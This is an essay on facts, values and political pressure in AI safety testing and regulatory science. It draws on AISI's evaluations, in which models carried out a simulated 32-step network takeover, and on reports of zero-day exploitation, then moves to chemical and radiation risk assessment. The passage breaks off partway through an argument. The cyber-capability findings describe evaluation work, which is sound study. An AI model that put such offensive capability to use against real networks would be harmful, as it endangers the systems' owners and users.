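# Can AI safety testing be insulated from political pressure? Facts and values in regulatory science

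## What a safety test tells a regulator and what it leaves open

Regulators of hazardous products, such as drugs, pesticides and aircraft, depend on technical tests. A test yields a finding, such as the dose at which a chemical causes tumours in rats, and someone must then decide whether to allow the product and on what terms. Scholars and officials have argued for decades about whether the finding can be separated from the decision, and how to protect testers from people who want a particular answer. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, where government institutes, companies and non-profits test whether new models could help someone do serious harm.

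In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the US company Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how testers directed the model to attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

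That result contains no statement about safety. Before a regulator can get from "3 in 10" to "this model is unsafe" or "do not release it", the regulator needs several more statements:

1. *The true success rate is high enough to matter.* Ten attempts fix a rate only loosely. If the attempts were independent, the result fits any underlying rate from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at the cap.
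2. *The attack would work outside the simulation.* The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network. It could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.
3. *The model would give attackers something they lack.* Experts may not need the help, and novices may not know how to use it. AISI commissioned a randomised trial of this question, which RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports, with 157 participants. The trial ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview was available.
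4. *The harm would outweigh the benefit to defenders.* The skill that breaks into a network also finds the holes that its owner should close.
5. *The risk that remains is more than society should accept.*
6. *A developer should withhold a model that carries such a risk.* The alternatives include selling it with filters or only to vetted customers.

More testing could show whether the attack works against a defended network, or how much a novice gains, but no amount of testing could show how much risk people should accept. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the drafters of international standards, makes a similar distinction. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It also separates risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk,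 from risk evaluation, which judges whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word "safety" as a label where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Some philosophers doubt that "unsafe" can be cleanly separated into a factual description and an evaluation. *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), a dissertation from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, places risk and safety among the "thick" concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, as "cruel" does. It rejects the traditional account, which treats such a word as a factual description with an evaluation added. If that is right, a tester who writes "unsafe" has already made an evaluation, and it can't be removed to leave a purely factual description. The tester can still avoid the word and write "completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts".

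The score by itself settles little about whether to release a model. Anthropic had already decided against general release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says this was because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. The company added that its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. Later that month OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which had finished the same simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cyber capability but below "Critical", a level it reserves for models that can, for example, develop working zero-day exploits against many hardened systems without human help. It released the model with additional safeguards. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that in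 new tests GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April score, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10.

Two models had reached 3 in 10, but one developer sold its model and the other withheld its own. Part of the difference was factual, since Anthropic reported zero-day exploits of a kind that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 did not produce. But OpenAI also had to choose where "Critical" begins, and Anthropic chose to be stricter than its own policy required. The test results did not determine either choice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later built its Claude Fable models to offer Mythos-level capabilities more widely.

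### Facts, values and the value-free ideal

The gap between the score and the decision is an instance of the fact-value distinction, which separates claims about how things are from claims about what is good, acceptable or required. Its best-known source is a passage in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morals reason for a while about what is the case and then begin, without explanation, to speak of what ought to be. The lesson, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)*, is that nobody can simply deduce a statement of moral obligation from statements of fact.

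Hume pointed out that an argument that ends in "ought" needs an "ought" among its premises. "Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic ought not to release it" is therefore invalid. Adding the premise "no company ought to release a model that can do this" makes it valid and gives opponents a specific claim to dispute. The argument also depends on the facts. If the attack turned out to work only on networks that nobody runs, the argument would fail, whatever anyone thought about risk.

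The German sociologist Max Weber turned the logical point into a rule of professional conduct. In a 1917 essay, he demanded that scholars keep the facts they have established separate from their own evaluation of them, and tell their audience which of the two they are offering. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Values in Science*, stresses that for Weber values help scientists see what is significant, and that science could not proceed without them. *Practical Values and Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision-making* (Todt, Rodríguez Alcázar and Luján, 2010) instead counts Weber among the thinkers who denied practical goals any role in choosing between theories. The two readings are compatible, because values may guide which question a scholar asks without deciding the answer.

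Philosophers of science gave that thought its modern form, the value-free ideal, only in the 1950s and 1960s. As Douglas says, the name is misleading, because the ideal allows some values. It depends on a distinction between epistemic values, which concern getting at the truth, and non-epistemic values, which are social, ethical, economic or political. The standard list of epistemic values is Thomas Kuhn's: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. In Douglas's statement of the ideal, social and ethical values may influence which projects scientists take up and which methods they consider ethical, but only epistemic values may count when they judge what the evidence supports. The ideal also lets people use other values afterwards, when they decide what to do with the result.

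In the AISI test, the ideal allows AISI to study cyberattacks because they hurt people, and to use a simulated network because attacking a real one would be wrong. It also allows ministers to respond to the result with a warning, a law or no action. It forbids a tester to count a doubtful attempt as a success because a ban would be welcome, or to call a clear result "inconclusive" because it would embarrass a company.

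The value-free ideal is a norm, so examples of scientists who fall short of it do not refute it. Historians and sociologists have collected many such examples, but a defender can accept them all and reply that scientists should try harder. To refute the ideal, a critic has to show that scientists cannot or should not follow it.

### Regulatory science

The critics' case looks strongest in regulatory science, the research and testing that inform regulatory decisions. Academic research aims mainly at knowledge, while regulatory science, as Todt and colleagues describe it, aims at a decision. Its results bear directly on health or the environment, so companies, consumers and politicians watch it closely. The data are often scarce, or fit several incompatible hypotheses. Experts usually work under deadlines and can seldom wait for better data, because delay also harms people, such as patients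 who go without a useful drug or people who go on breathing a toxic substance.

These conditions change what counts as a good method. Traditionally, researchers find out whether a chemical causes cancer by studying exposed human populations or dosing laboratory animals. Todt and colleagues estimate that either method takes five to seven years and costs around two million dollars per substance. Some agencies, including California's, therefore authorised short-term tests, which are much faster and cheaper but slightly less reliable. These may still be the better method for an agency with a long list of untested chemicals, since each chemical stays on the market while it waits to be tested. Standards of proof shift for the same reason. By academic standards, a substance is presumed harmless until someone proves otherwise, and a regulator who adopts that standard will leave more toxic products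 on sale.

A radioactive waste dump at Maxey Flats, Kentucky, shows the difficulty. Ten years after the dump opened, plutonium and other radioactive material turned up two miles away. One group of scientists blamed careless handling, which would have let the material spread over the surface. Another blamed the choice of site and the geology beneath it. The data fitted both explanations. The authorities trusted the first group and kept the dump open. Later measurements found more plutonium at greater depth, which ruled out the surface explanation, and the authorities closed the site after severe environmental damage. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whose study of the case Todt and colleagues retell, argued that the authorities should have closed the dump immediately, whichever explanation proved true. In her view, until the evidence settled the question, they should have acted on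 the hypothesis that better protected the public.

A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that the authorities could have closed the dump as a precaution while the scientists went on reporting that the evidence did not favour either side. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether this reply works in general. It fails if scientists must decide how much evidence is enough before they can report it, because that decision depends on which mistake would be worse (the argument from inductive risk).

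AI testing shows the features of regulatory science in an acute form. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, examined GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, using versions slightly different from the one OpenAI deployed. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, by 27 July. On 23 July CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, published a joint assessment with AISI. The two institutes had run only a selection of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber capability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They found that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. A longer study would have produced firmer results, but it would have been published after the weights were released.

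### Who tests AI systems

Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards. The US government's tester is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department that took the name CAISSI in 2026. It works through agreements with developers. When it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. AISI does similar work for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and can evaluate them itself. Third-party evaluators, which are separate from both developers and governments, include SecureBio; the security company Irregular; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete alone.

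Many of these testers may examine the same model. Besides OpenAI's own staff, CAISI, AISI, Irregular, SecureBio and Apollo Research all tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI published summaries of their findings in its system card and decided the model's rating itself.

### Free of values, free of interference

All of these testers raise two separate worries, that their findings may contain value judgments and that somebody may interfere with their work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, covers the second. CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings, though the report named no finding that anyone had altered. Others thought that closeness to the president might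 bring the centre more prominence and money.

Even if every number CAISSI produced met the value-free ideal, an official could still withhold the numbers or press the staff to change them. A testing body with its own budget, secure jobs and a legal right to publish would still have to choose how many tokens to allow for each attempt, whether to put defenders in the simulated network, and how many successes justify a warning. The staff's own values could shape those choices even if no minister interfered.

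Whether values enter safety findings and whether officials interfere with them are different questions. Even if values enter every finding, that alone does not entitle a minister to rewrite one. A testing body that announces in advance that it will err on the side of caution has made a value choice openly, and an official who demands a different number after seeing the result has interfered. Nor does a proven case of meddling show that value-free findings are impossible. The questions do overlap, because if a finding already includes a judgement about which errors are worse, elected officials have some claim to make that judgement, and interference becomes harder to tell from legitimate direction. In its 1983 "Red Book", the US National Research Council tried to mark the boundary for chemicals by separating risk assessment from risk management.

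Whether insulation is possible therefore depends largely on what a government wants to protect, which might be the agenda, the finding, its publication or the decision. Insulating any of these means setting up rules and structures that make political pressure on it harder to apply or easier to see.

The agenda is the choice of which models and which harms to test. Governments steer it openly. CAISI, for example, said that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. The value-free ideal allows this, although a government could also use the agenda to prevent tests that are likely to produce bad news. The finding is the result and the claim it supports, such as "3 of 10" and the sentence about small, weakly defended networks. The case for protection is strongest for the finding, because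 a minister's wishes have no bearing on how many attempts succeeded.

Publication is harder to judge. An accurate finding is little use to a public that never sees it, but a detailed account of a working attack may help attackers, and some of CAISI's testing takes place in classified settings. Fully insulating the decision would let people whom nobody elected decide how much risk is tolerable. That objection applies only if the decision belongs to an elected government, and with Mythos Preview it belonged to Anthropic.

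## Separating risk assessment from risk management

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book after its cover, followed a decade of disputes over chemicals that might cause cancer. Until about 1970, American regulators had worried mainly about poisoning. They found the highest dose that did laboratory animals no visible harm, divided it by a safety factor and allowed exposures below the result. This method worked poorly for cancer because, for many carcinogens, nobody could demonstrate a harmless dose above zero. Chemists were also learning to detect smaller traces, so they kept finding suspect substances. Of some 5 million known chemicals, more than 70,000 were in commercial use, and researchers had tested about 7,000 for carcinogenicity. About 1,500 had reportedly caused cancer in animals, and scientists had definitely linked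 fewer than 30 to cancer in people.

Regulators had to act on this evidence anyway, and the law did not always let them weigh it. The Delaney clause of 1958 forbade any food additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals, whatever the dose. When the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because of rat studies, critics called the doses unrealistic, and Congress passed a law to keep saccharin on sale. Miranda Bogen also recounts in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) that four federal agencies estimated very different risks from the same studies because they extrapolated differently, and that both industry and public-interest groups sued.

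Some critics feared that agencies were bending the science towards decisions they had already made. The American Industrial Health Council, a trade group, proposed a separate science panel, and others wanted a single body to assess risks for the whole government. Congress asked for a study of these ideas, and a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, worked on it from October 1981 to January 1983.

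### Four steps and a hand-over

The committee defined risk assessment as the use of the factual base to describe what exposure to a hazard does to people's health. It divided the work into four steps. Suppose that an agency suspects a factory solvent:

1. *Hazard identification* asks whether the solvent can cause cancer at all. The evidence may come from studies of exposed workers, experiments on animals, quick laboratory tests for genetic damage, or the solvent's chemical resemblance to known carcinogens.
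2. *Dose-response assessment* asks how the chance of cancer changes with the dose. The assessor often has only one or two data points, from rodents given the highest dose they can tolerate and half that dose. From these the assessor has to extrapolate down to ordinary doses and across from rodents to people.
3. *Exposure assessment* asks how many people take in the solvent, how much of it and for how long. Someone who uses it in a small, unventilated room breathes far more vapour than someone who uses it outdoors.
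4. *Risk characterization* combines the second and third steps into an estimate of harm, with its uncertainties. If a working lifetime of typical exposure adds 2 cancers per 10,000 people, and 50,000 people have that exposure, the estimate is 10 extra cancers.

The estimate then goes to the risk manager, who may ban the solvent, cap its concentration, require ventilation or do nothing. The manager weighs the 10 cancers against costs, engineering limits, the law and politics. According to the National Research Council, this choice requires value judgments about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable. Work also goes back to the assessor, since an agency considering ventilation needs a new estimate of the risk with ventilation in place.

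The Red Book recommended that agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. It concluded that moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies was "not appropriate", although later writers often credit it with separating scientists from policymakers institutionally. The committee had compared agencies with different degrees of separation and found no clear advantage in any structure. It also thought that a separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and that scientists and policymakers had to keep talking. The main problem, in the committee's view, was missing knowledge, which no reorganisation would supply.

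It proposed new procedures rather than new organisations. It recommended that agencies write down each assessment and explain the choices in it, have independent scientists review the major ones, and follow uniform guidelines for filling gaps in the evidence.

### Policy inside the assessment

The guidelines mattered because the committee had found that risk assessment, which it treated as the scientific stage, also involved policy choices. It listed 25 points in hazard identification, and 13 in dose-response assessment, where an assessor may have to choose between several scientifically plausible options. These choices include whether to count benign tumours as evidence of cancer, which strain of mouse to use when one is more sensitive than another, and whether one positive experiment should outweigh a negative one.

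Such choices can greatly change the answer. A 1981 study applied three mathematical models to the same data on rats fed a nitrosamine, a carcinogen found in some foods, to estimate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold spread. Converting doses from animals to humans can change the estimated risk by a further factor of up to 35. If both choices pushed in the same direction, two competent assessors using the same data could produce estimates that differ by a factor of about 3,000.

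The committee called these choices risk assessment policy, to distinguish them from the political and economic choices of risk management. It accepted that they involve policy even when a scientist makes them. An assessor may regard picking the most sensitive mice as a scientific judgment, while an official sees it as a decision about how cautious to be.

A default assumption settles such a choice in advance for every case. The National Research Council described two ways in which the wish to regulate, or not to, could enter an assessment. An agency might adopt cautious options for every chemical because it favours caution. Or it might use cautious options for chemicals it wants to restrict and lenient ones for those it wants to leave alone. A published default makes the second practice much harder, because an assessor who departs from it for one company's product has to explain why. It does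 not prevent the first, because whoever writes the default sets the degree of caution for every case it covers.

Suppose, for example, that a radiation dose of 1,000 millisieverts (mSv, a unit that adjusts for biological effect) adds 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, and that nobody has reliable data at much lower doses. A linear no-threshold model draws a straight line from the added risk at 1,000 mSv down to zero at zero dose, so a hundredth of the dose carries a hundredth of the added risk. A threshold model might assume no added risk up to 100 mSv, then a straight line up to the same risk at 1,000 mSv.

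| Dose (mSv) | Extra cancers per 10,000 people, linear model | Extra cancers per 10,000 people, 100 mSv threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 56 |
| 500 | 250 | 222 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Both models fit the one observation exactly. At 500 mSv their predictions are still too close for a modest study to tell them apart, but at 10 mSv the threshold model predicts no cancers and the other predicts 5. A regulator who uses the threshold model has no health reason to spend money on reducing a dose of 10 mSv. The threshold model also requires an assumption about whether doses add up over time. A nuclear worker who receives 50 mSv a year, the US occupational limit, accumulates 1,000 mSv in 20 years. If the total counts, both models predict that the worker's risk rises by 5 percentage points, but if the threshold applies to each year separately, the threshold model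 predicts no increase.

### Questions that science cannot answer

Scientists cannot simply test the two models at low doses. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explained why in his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*. He used the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer.

Weinberg's main example concerned mutations in mice. High-dose experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the response is linear, 150 millirem (1.5 mSv), close to the annual public dose standard-setters then accepted, should raise the rate by 0.15/30, or 0.5%. He calculated that checking this increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60%.

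The numbers are so large because chance variation obscures a small effect, and halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of subjects needed. Studies of people have the same problem. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026, gives the expected share of Americans who die of solid cancers as 20%, or 2,000 in 10,000. Suppose that a dose of 10 mSv adds 5 deaths to those 2,000. Researchers would need about 10 million exposed people and 10 million unexposed people, alike in every other respect, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Differences in smoking and diet alone could easily hide or imitate an increase of that size.

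As of 1983, the largest animal experiment on record had used 24,000 mice and aimed only to measure the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators were often concerned with risks as low as 1 in 100,000. The data at first seemed to show a threshold for bladder tumours. When analysts replotted them on a finer scale, tumour incidence rose with dose even at the lowest doses.

Weinberg's argument concerns direct measurement, and other evidence can still narrow the choice. Biologists study how cells repair damaged DNA, and epidemiologists can pool many studies. The nuclear regulator cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, so the 100 mSv in the table is only an illustration. But there is still a range of doses at which nobody can observe the answer. Weinberg thought that scientists had a duty to say where the science stops,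 and that the public had a right to join the argument beyond that point.

### An order to reconsider the linear model

In 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described its choice in much the same way. It acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether radiation causes cancer at very low doses, or whether any such effect is proportional to dose. It adopted the linear no-threshold model "as a policy matter" because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. Every reduction in dose brings some benefit under that model, so the commission required its licensees, including hospitals and power plants, to stay below the dose limits and to keep exposures "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

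Three petitions in 2015 asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to abandon the linear no-threshold model, on the theory that low doses of radiation are good for people. The petitioners wanted to double the dose limit for workers, raise the public's limit to match, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The commission rejected the petitions in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021). A commissioner who voted for the rejection wrote that the agency should not weaken its limits without convincing evidence that low doses are harmless. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to relax the rules, which is a judgment about which mistake would be worse (inductive risk).

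President Donald Trump challenged the default on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of expanding US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The order said the regulator's models "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", such as making plants protect people from radiation below natural background levels. It added that excessive caution about nuclear power ignores the risks of other energy sources. The order told the regulator to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". Bogen overstates this as an instruction to adopt such limits, although the order left little doubt about which result the president preferred.

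Critics replied that the science had not changed. Bogen points out that the order cited no evidence for its claims and did not respond to any new data. In the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026), the nuclear engineer Katy Huff argued that weakening the rules without new research would not even speed up reactor construction.

The order combines a question for risk assessors, whether the linear model has a sound scientific basis, with a question for risk managers, whether reducing small radiation risks is worth the cost when coal and gas also harm people. An elected president has a strong claim to influence the answer to the second question. But by attacking the model, the order used risk-management reasons to support a change in the scientific assessment.

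The regulator largely separated them again. Its July 2026 proposal kept the linear model as the best one with broad scientific support, and found that current science does not justify a threshold below which radiation causes no cancer. But it proposed deleting ALARA. In its view, the principle had lost its emphasis on what was reasonable, and licensees were spending heavily to remove tiny doses. A "graded approach" would require stronger precautions as doses approached the limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the regulator's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a second rule on top of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit.

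The regulator may have kept the linear model partly for legal reasons. *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the regulator had reviewed the model from 2015 to 2021 and that little new evidence had appeared since. Keeping the model therefore made the new rule easier to defend in court. If that influenced the decision, a written scientific record protected the finding even though the regulator was responding to a direct presidential order.

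The physicist Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agreed that the regulator had got the science right. But he told Reuters that the new rule would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money" (*US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, The Daily Record, 2026). The regulator estimated that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year. Nieh said that the dose limits were not changing. The standard limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let some workers exceed the annual limit if they stayed within a multi-year one, and would let operators apply for higher public limits case by case.

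The separation was not perfect either. The proposal calls it "overly simplistic" to infer from the linear model that even the lowest dose raises the risk of cancer, and refers to using "selected aspects" of the model. A reader could take this as a fair account of the uncertainty or as a concession to the White House. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA, and that the nuclear regulator's final rules were due in November 2026.

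### Later versions of the separation

The National Research Council changed its advice over the following decades. *Understanding Risk* (1996) objected to treating risk characterization as a summary that experts write at the end. A technically excellent assessment may still be useless if it answers a question that none of the people affected were asking. The report recommended that analysts and people with a stake in the decision work together from the start, alternating analysis with discussion. In the solvent example, workers might say at the outset that they care about miscarriages as well as cancer, which would change the studies the assessor looks for.

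*Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the four steps but added a planning stage before them, in which managers, assessors and affected groups decide which problem to solve and which options the assessment should compare. It also recommended that agencies state their defaults, including those they had been using without saying so, and set standards of evidence for departing from them. The report still insisted that managers must not steer the results towards the option they prefer. Politics may therefore influence the choice of problem and options but not the findings, much as the value-free ideal requires.

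The European Union chose the organisational split that the Red Book had advised against. In the 1990s the mad cow disease epidemic destroyed public trust in official reassurances about beef, especially in Britain, where the ministry responsible for food safety also promoted farming. A 2002 law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks but cannot approve or ban anything. Those decisions belong to the European Commission and the member states, which must take account of EFSA's opinion but may also consider other legitimate factors and the precautionary principle. Because EFSA publishes its opinion, anyone can see when politicians depart from it. The opinion still involves risk assessment policy, since an EFSA panel has to decide which studies to trust and how to fill the gaps between them.

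The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for two UN agencies, addressed that problem. A rule in its 2004 manual makes risk managers responsible for setting risk assessment policy before an assessment begins, and tells them to consult the assessors and everyone else with an interest. The science policy scholar Erik Millstone reports in his March 2026 slides, *In regulatory policy-making, how do, and should, science and politics interact?*, that the member governments unanimously agreed in July 2007 to give their own scientific advisers such guidance.

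Millstone charges that policymakers rarely set the assumptions behind risk assessments openly, so their scientific advisers set them covertly and present them as science. He adds that these advisers are too often paid consultants to the companies whose products they evaluate, and that they give those products the benefit of the doubt. His main example is EFSA's 2013 review of the sweetener aspartame. The panel treated as reliable 62 of the 81 studies that indicated no harm and none of the 73 that indicated possible harm.

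Those counts are suspicious, but they don't prove that the panel applied a double standard. The alarming studies may have been worse, and a panel that applied one standard to all 154 could have reached the same result. To find out, someone has to check whether the panel's reasons for rejecting the alarming studies would also have disqualified the reassuring ones. A written policy, fixed before the panel read the studies, would have made that check much easier.

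Millstone also faults the Red Book for presenting science as coming first and values as entering only afterwards. This criticism fits how many agencies have used the Red Book better than it fits the text, which introduced the term "risk assessment policy" and acknowledged that assessors' choices involve policy judgments. The main disagreement is over who should make those choices. The Red Book recommended that an independent board of scientists draft the guidelines for agencies to adopt. Millstone argues that scientists have neither the competence nor the legitimacy to make policy judgments, and that only policymakers have the mandate.

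Executive Order 14300 is an awkward case for this view because a politician with a clear mandate openly told a regulator to reconsider a default. Supporters of the Codex rule can answer that it also requires consultation with assessors and everyone else concerned, and that the order asserted a scientific conclusion as well as a preference for less caution. But Codex explicitly assigns politicians the task of setting the default, so the difference between guidance and pressure then depends on how they set it and what reasons they give.

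### The case for separation in AI

Bogen, who works on AI policy, argues that AI governance is repeating the problems of chemical regulation in the 1970s. The science of measurement is immature, some harms may build up slowly and go unnoticed, and the companies that hold the best evidence profit from the product. When a developer says a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how far the choice of tests predetermined that conclusion, so a commercial decision can pass for a technical one. Bogen concludes from the radiation dispute, and from the Environmental Protection Agency's retreat from its IRIS programme of chemical assessments, that control over the default assumptions gives control over the conclusions.

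Bogen therefore wants AI companies and governments to separate assessing a model's risk from deciding whether to accept it. Policymakers and businesses would have to state publicly how much risk they are willing to impose, which would give people who disagree a specific claim to contest. For Claude Mythos Preview, the assessment would cover the model's success rate and what that implies for real networks. In a separate document, the company would state how likely a serious attack must be before it withholds a model, and why.

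Bogen expects the arguments to continue even with better measurement, and quotes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought risk assessment moved a political fight into a framework that only looked technical. People already affected by discriminatory hiring software may reasonably refuse to wait for a more precise estimate. Bogen concedes that the comparison with chemicals has limits. A small change to an AI model can alter its safety, whereas radiation behaves the same way every year. Restrictions on systems that produce text and images also raise questions of free expression that restrictions on solvents do not.

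Another difference is that the risk manager in the Red Book is a public agency that acts under laws passed by Congress and must defend its decisions in court. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI both rated the risk and decided to accept it. Separating these roles within the company would show outsiders how much risk it had accepted on their behalf, but would give them no say in that decision.

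## How much evidence is enough: the argument from inductive risk

The Red Book's separation works only if risk assessors can do their part without deciding which mistakes would be worse. Thirty years earlier, the philosopher Richard Rudner had argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid that decision.

Critics of value-free science often pointed out that scientists choose problems they care about, or that scientists are human and bring their biases to work. Rudner thought these arguments weak, since the value-free ideal allows the first and condemns the second. He wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist:

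1. Scientists, as part of doing science, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make ethical value judgments as part of doing science.

Rudner argued that a factory inspector checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison should demand much better evidence than one checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that was sure enough, and whether anyone had consciously asked how sure they needed to be.

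The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this danger "inductive risk", as Heather Douglas recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). It is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim when the evidence does not prove it. Hempel agreed with defenders of the value-free ideal that a value judgment is never evidence for a hypothesis. But he thought nobody could write an adequate rule for accepting hypotheses without first deciding how good or bad each outcome would be, including accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. When no practical decision depends on the answer, he thought those values should come from the goals of science itself, such as reliable and systematic knowledge.

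### The cost of each mistake

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, turns Rudner's fourth premise into a formula. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a product is hazardous. An agency can declare a hazard or stay silent. If it declares one, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has raised a false alarm, at a cost of C_false. If it stays silent, there is a probability of p that it has missed a real hazard, at a cost of C_miss. Declaring has the lower expected cost when

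(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose that p is 0.3, and set the cost of the less serious mistake at 1:

| Which mistake is worse | Cut-off | Expected cost of declaring | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is nine times worse | 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | Declare |
| A false alarm is three times worse | 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | Do not declare |

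Two agencies can therefore agree on all the evidence, and on p, and still disagree about whether to declare a hazard. Given p, the decision depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Someone has to judge how many false alarms would be worth raising to avoid one miss, but this doesn't require putting a dollar value on a cancer.

The formula gives correct answers a value of zero. Dressel's *Inductive risk* (2022) gives a more general version that also counts the value of being right. C_false becomes the difference in value between rightly staying silent and raising a false alarm, and C_miss the difference between catching a hazard and missing it. Dressel also gives scientific and social consequences separate weights that add up to 1. A scientist who follows the value-free ideal puts all the weight on the scientific consequences but still needs a cut-off, and sets it by asking,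 for example, whether a false result would mislead other researchers.

Many scientists never calculate p. They run a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as theirs, and they report an effect if that frequency is below a fixed level, usually 5%. Rudner thought that choosing the level involved a value judgment. He quoted a statistician who listed three levels in common use (5%, 1% and 0.3%) and wrote that there was "nothing sacred" about them.

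A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose an experiment has an even chance of detecting a real effect of a certain size at the 5% level. At the 1% level, the same experiment would miss the effect about 75% of the time, and at the 20% level about 21% of the time (assuming a one-sided test and normally distributed errors). Only a better experiment reduces both kinds of error, and better experiments cost money; Douglas cites roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study on 200 rats.

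A 5% significance level means that the test will raise a false alarm in one out of twenty cases where there is no effect. Rudner made the common mistake of thinking it means that a scientist who uses it will be wrong one time in twenty. If 10 of 1,000 chemicals are harmful and the test detects half of those, it will raise about 55 alarms, and about 50 of them will be false. The mistake does not damage Rudner's argument, but the difference between the two meanings makes a significance level a poor substitute for the cut-off in the formula.

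### Report the probability and let others decide

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he agreed that anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to weigh how bad a mistake would be, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept hypotheses.

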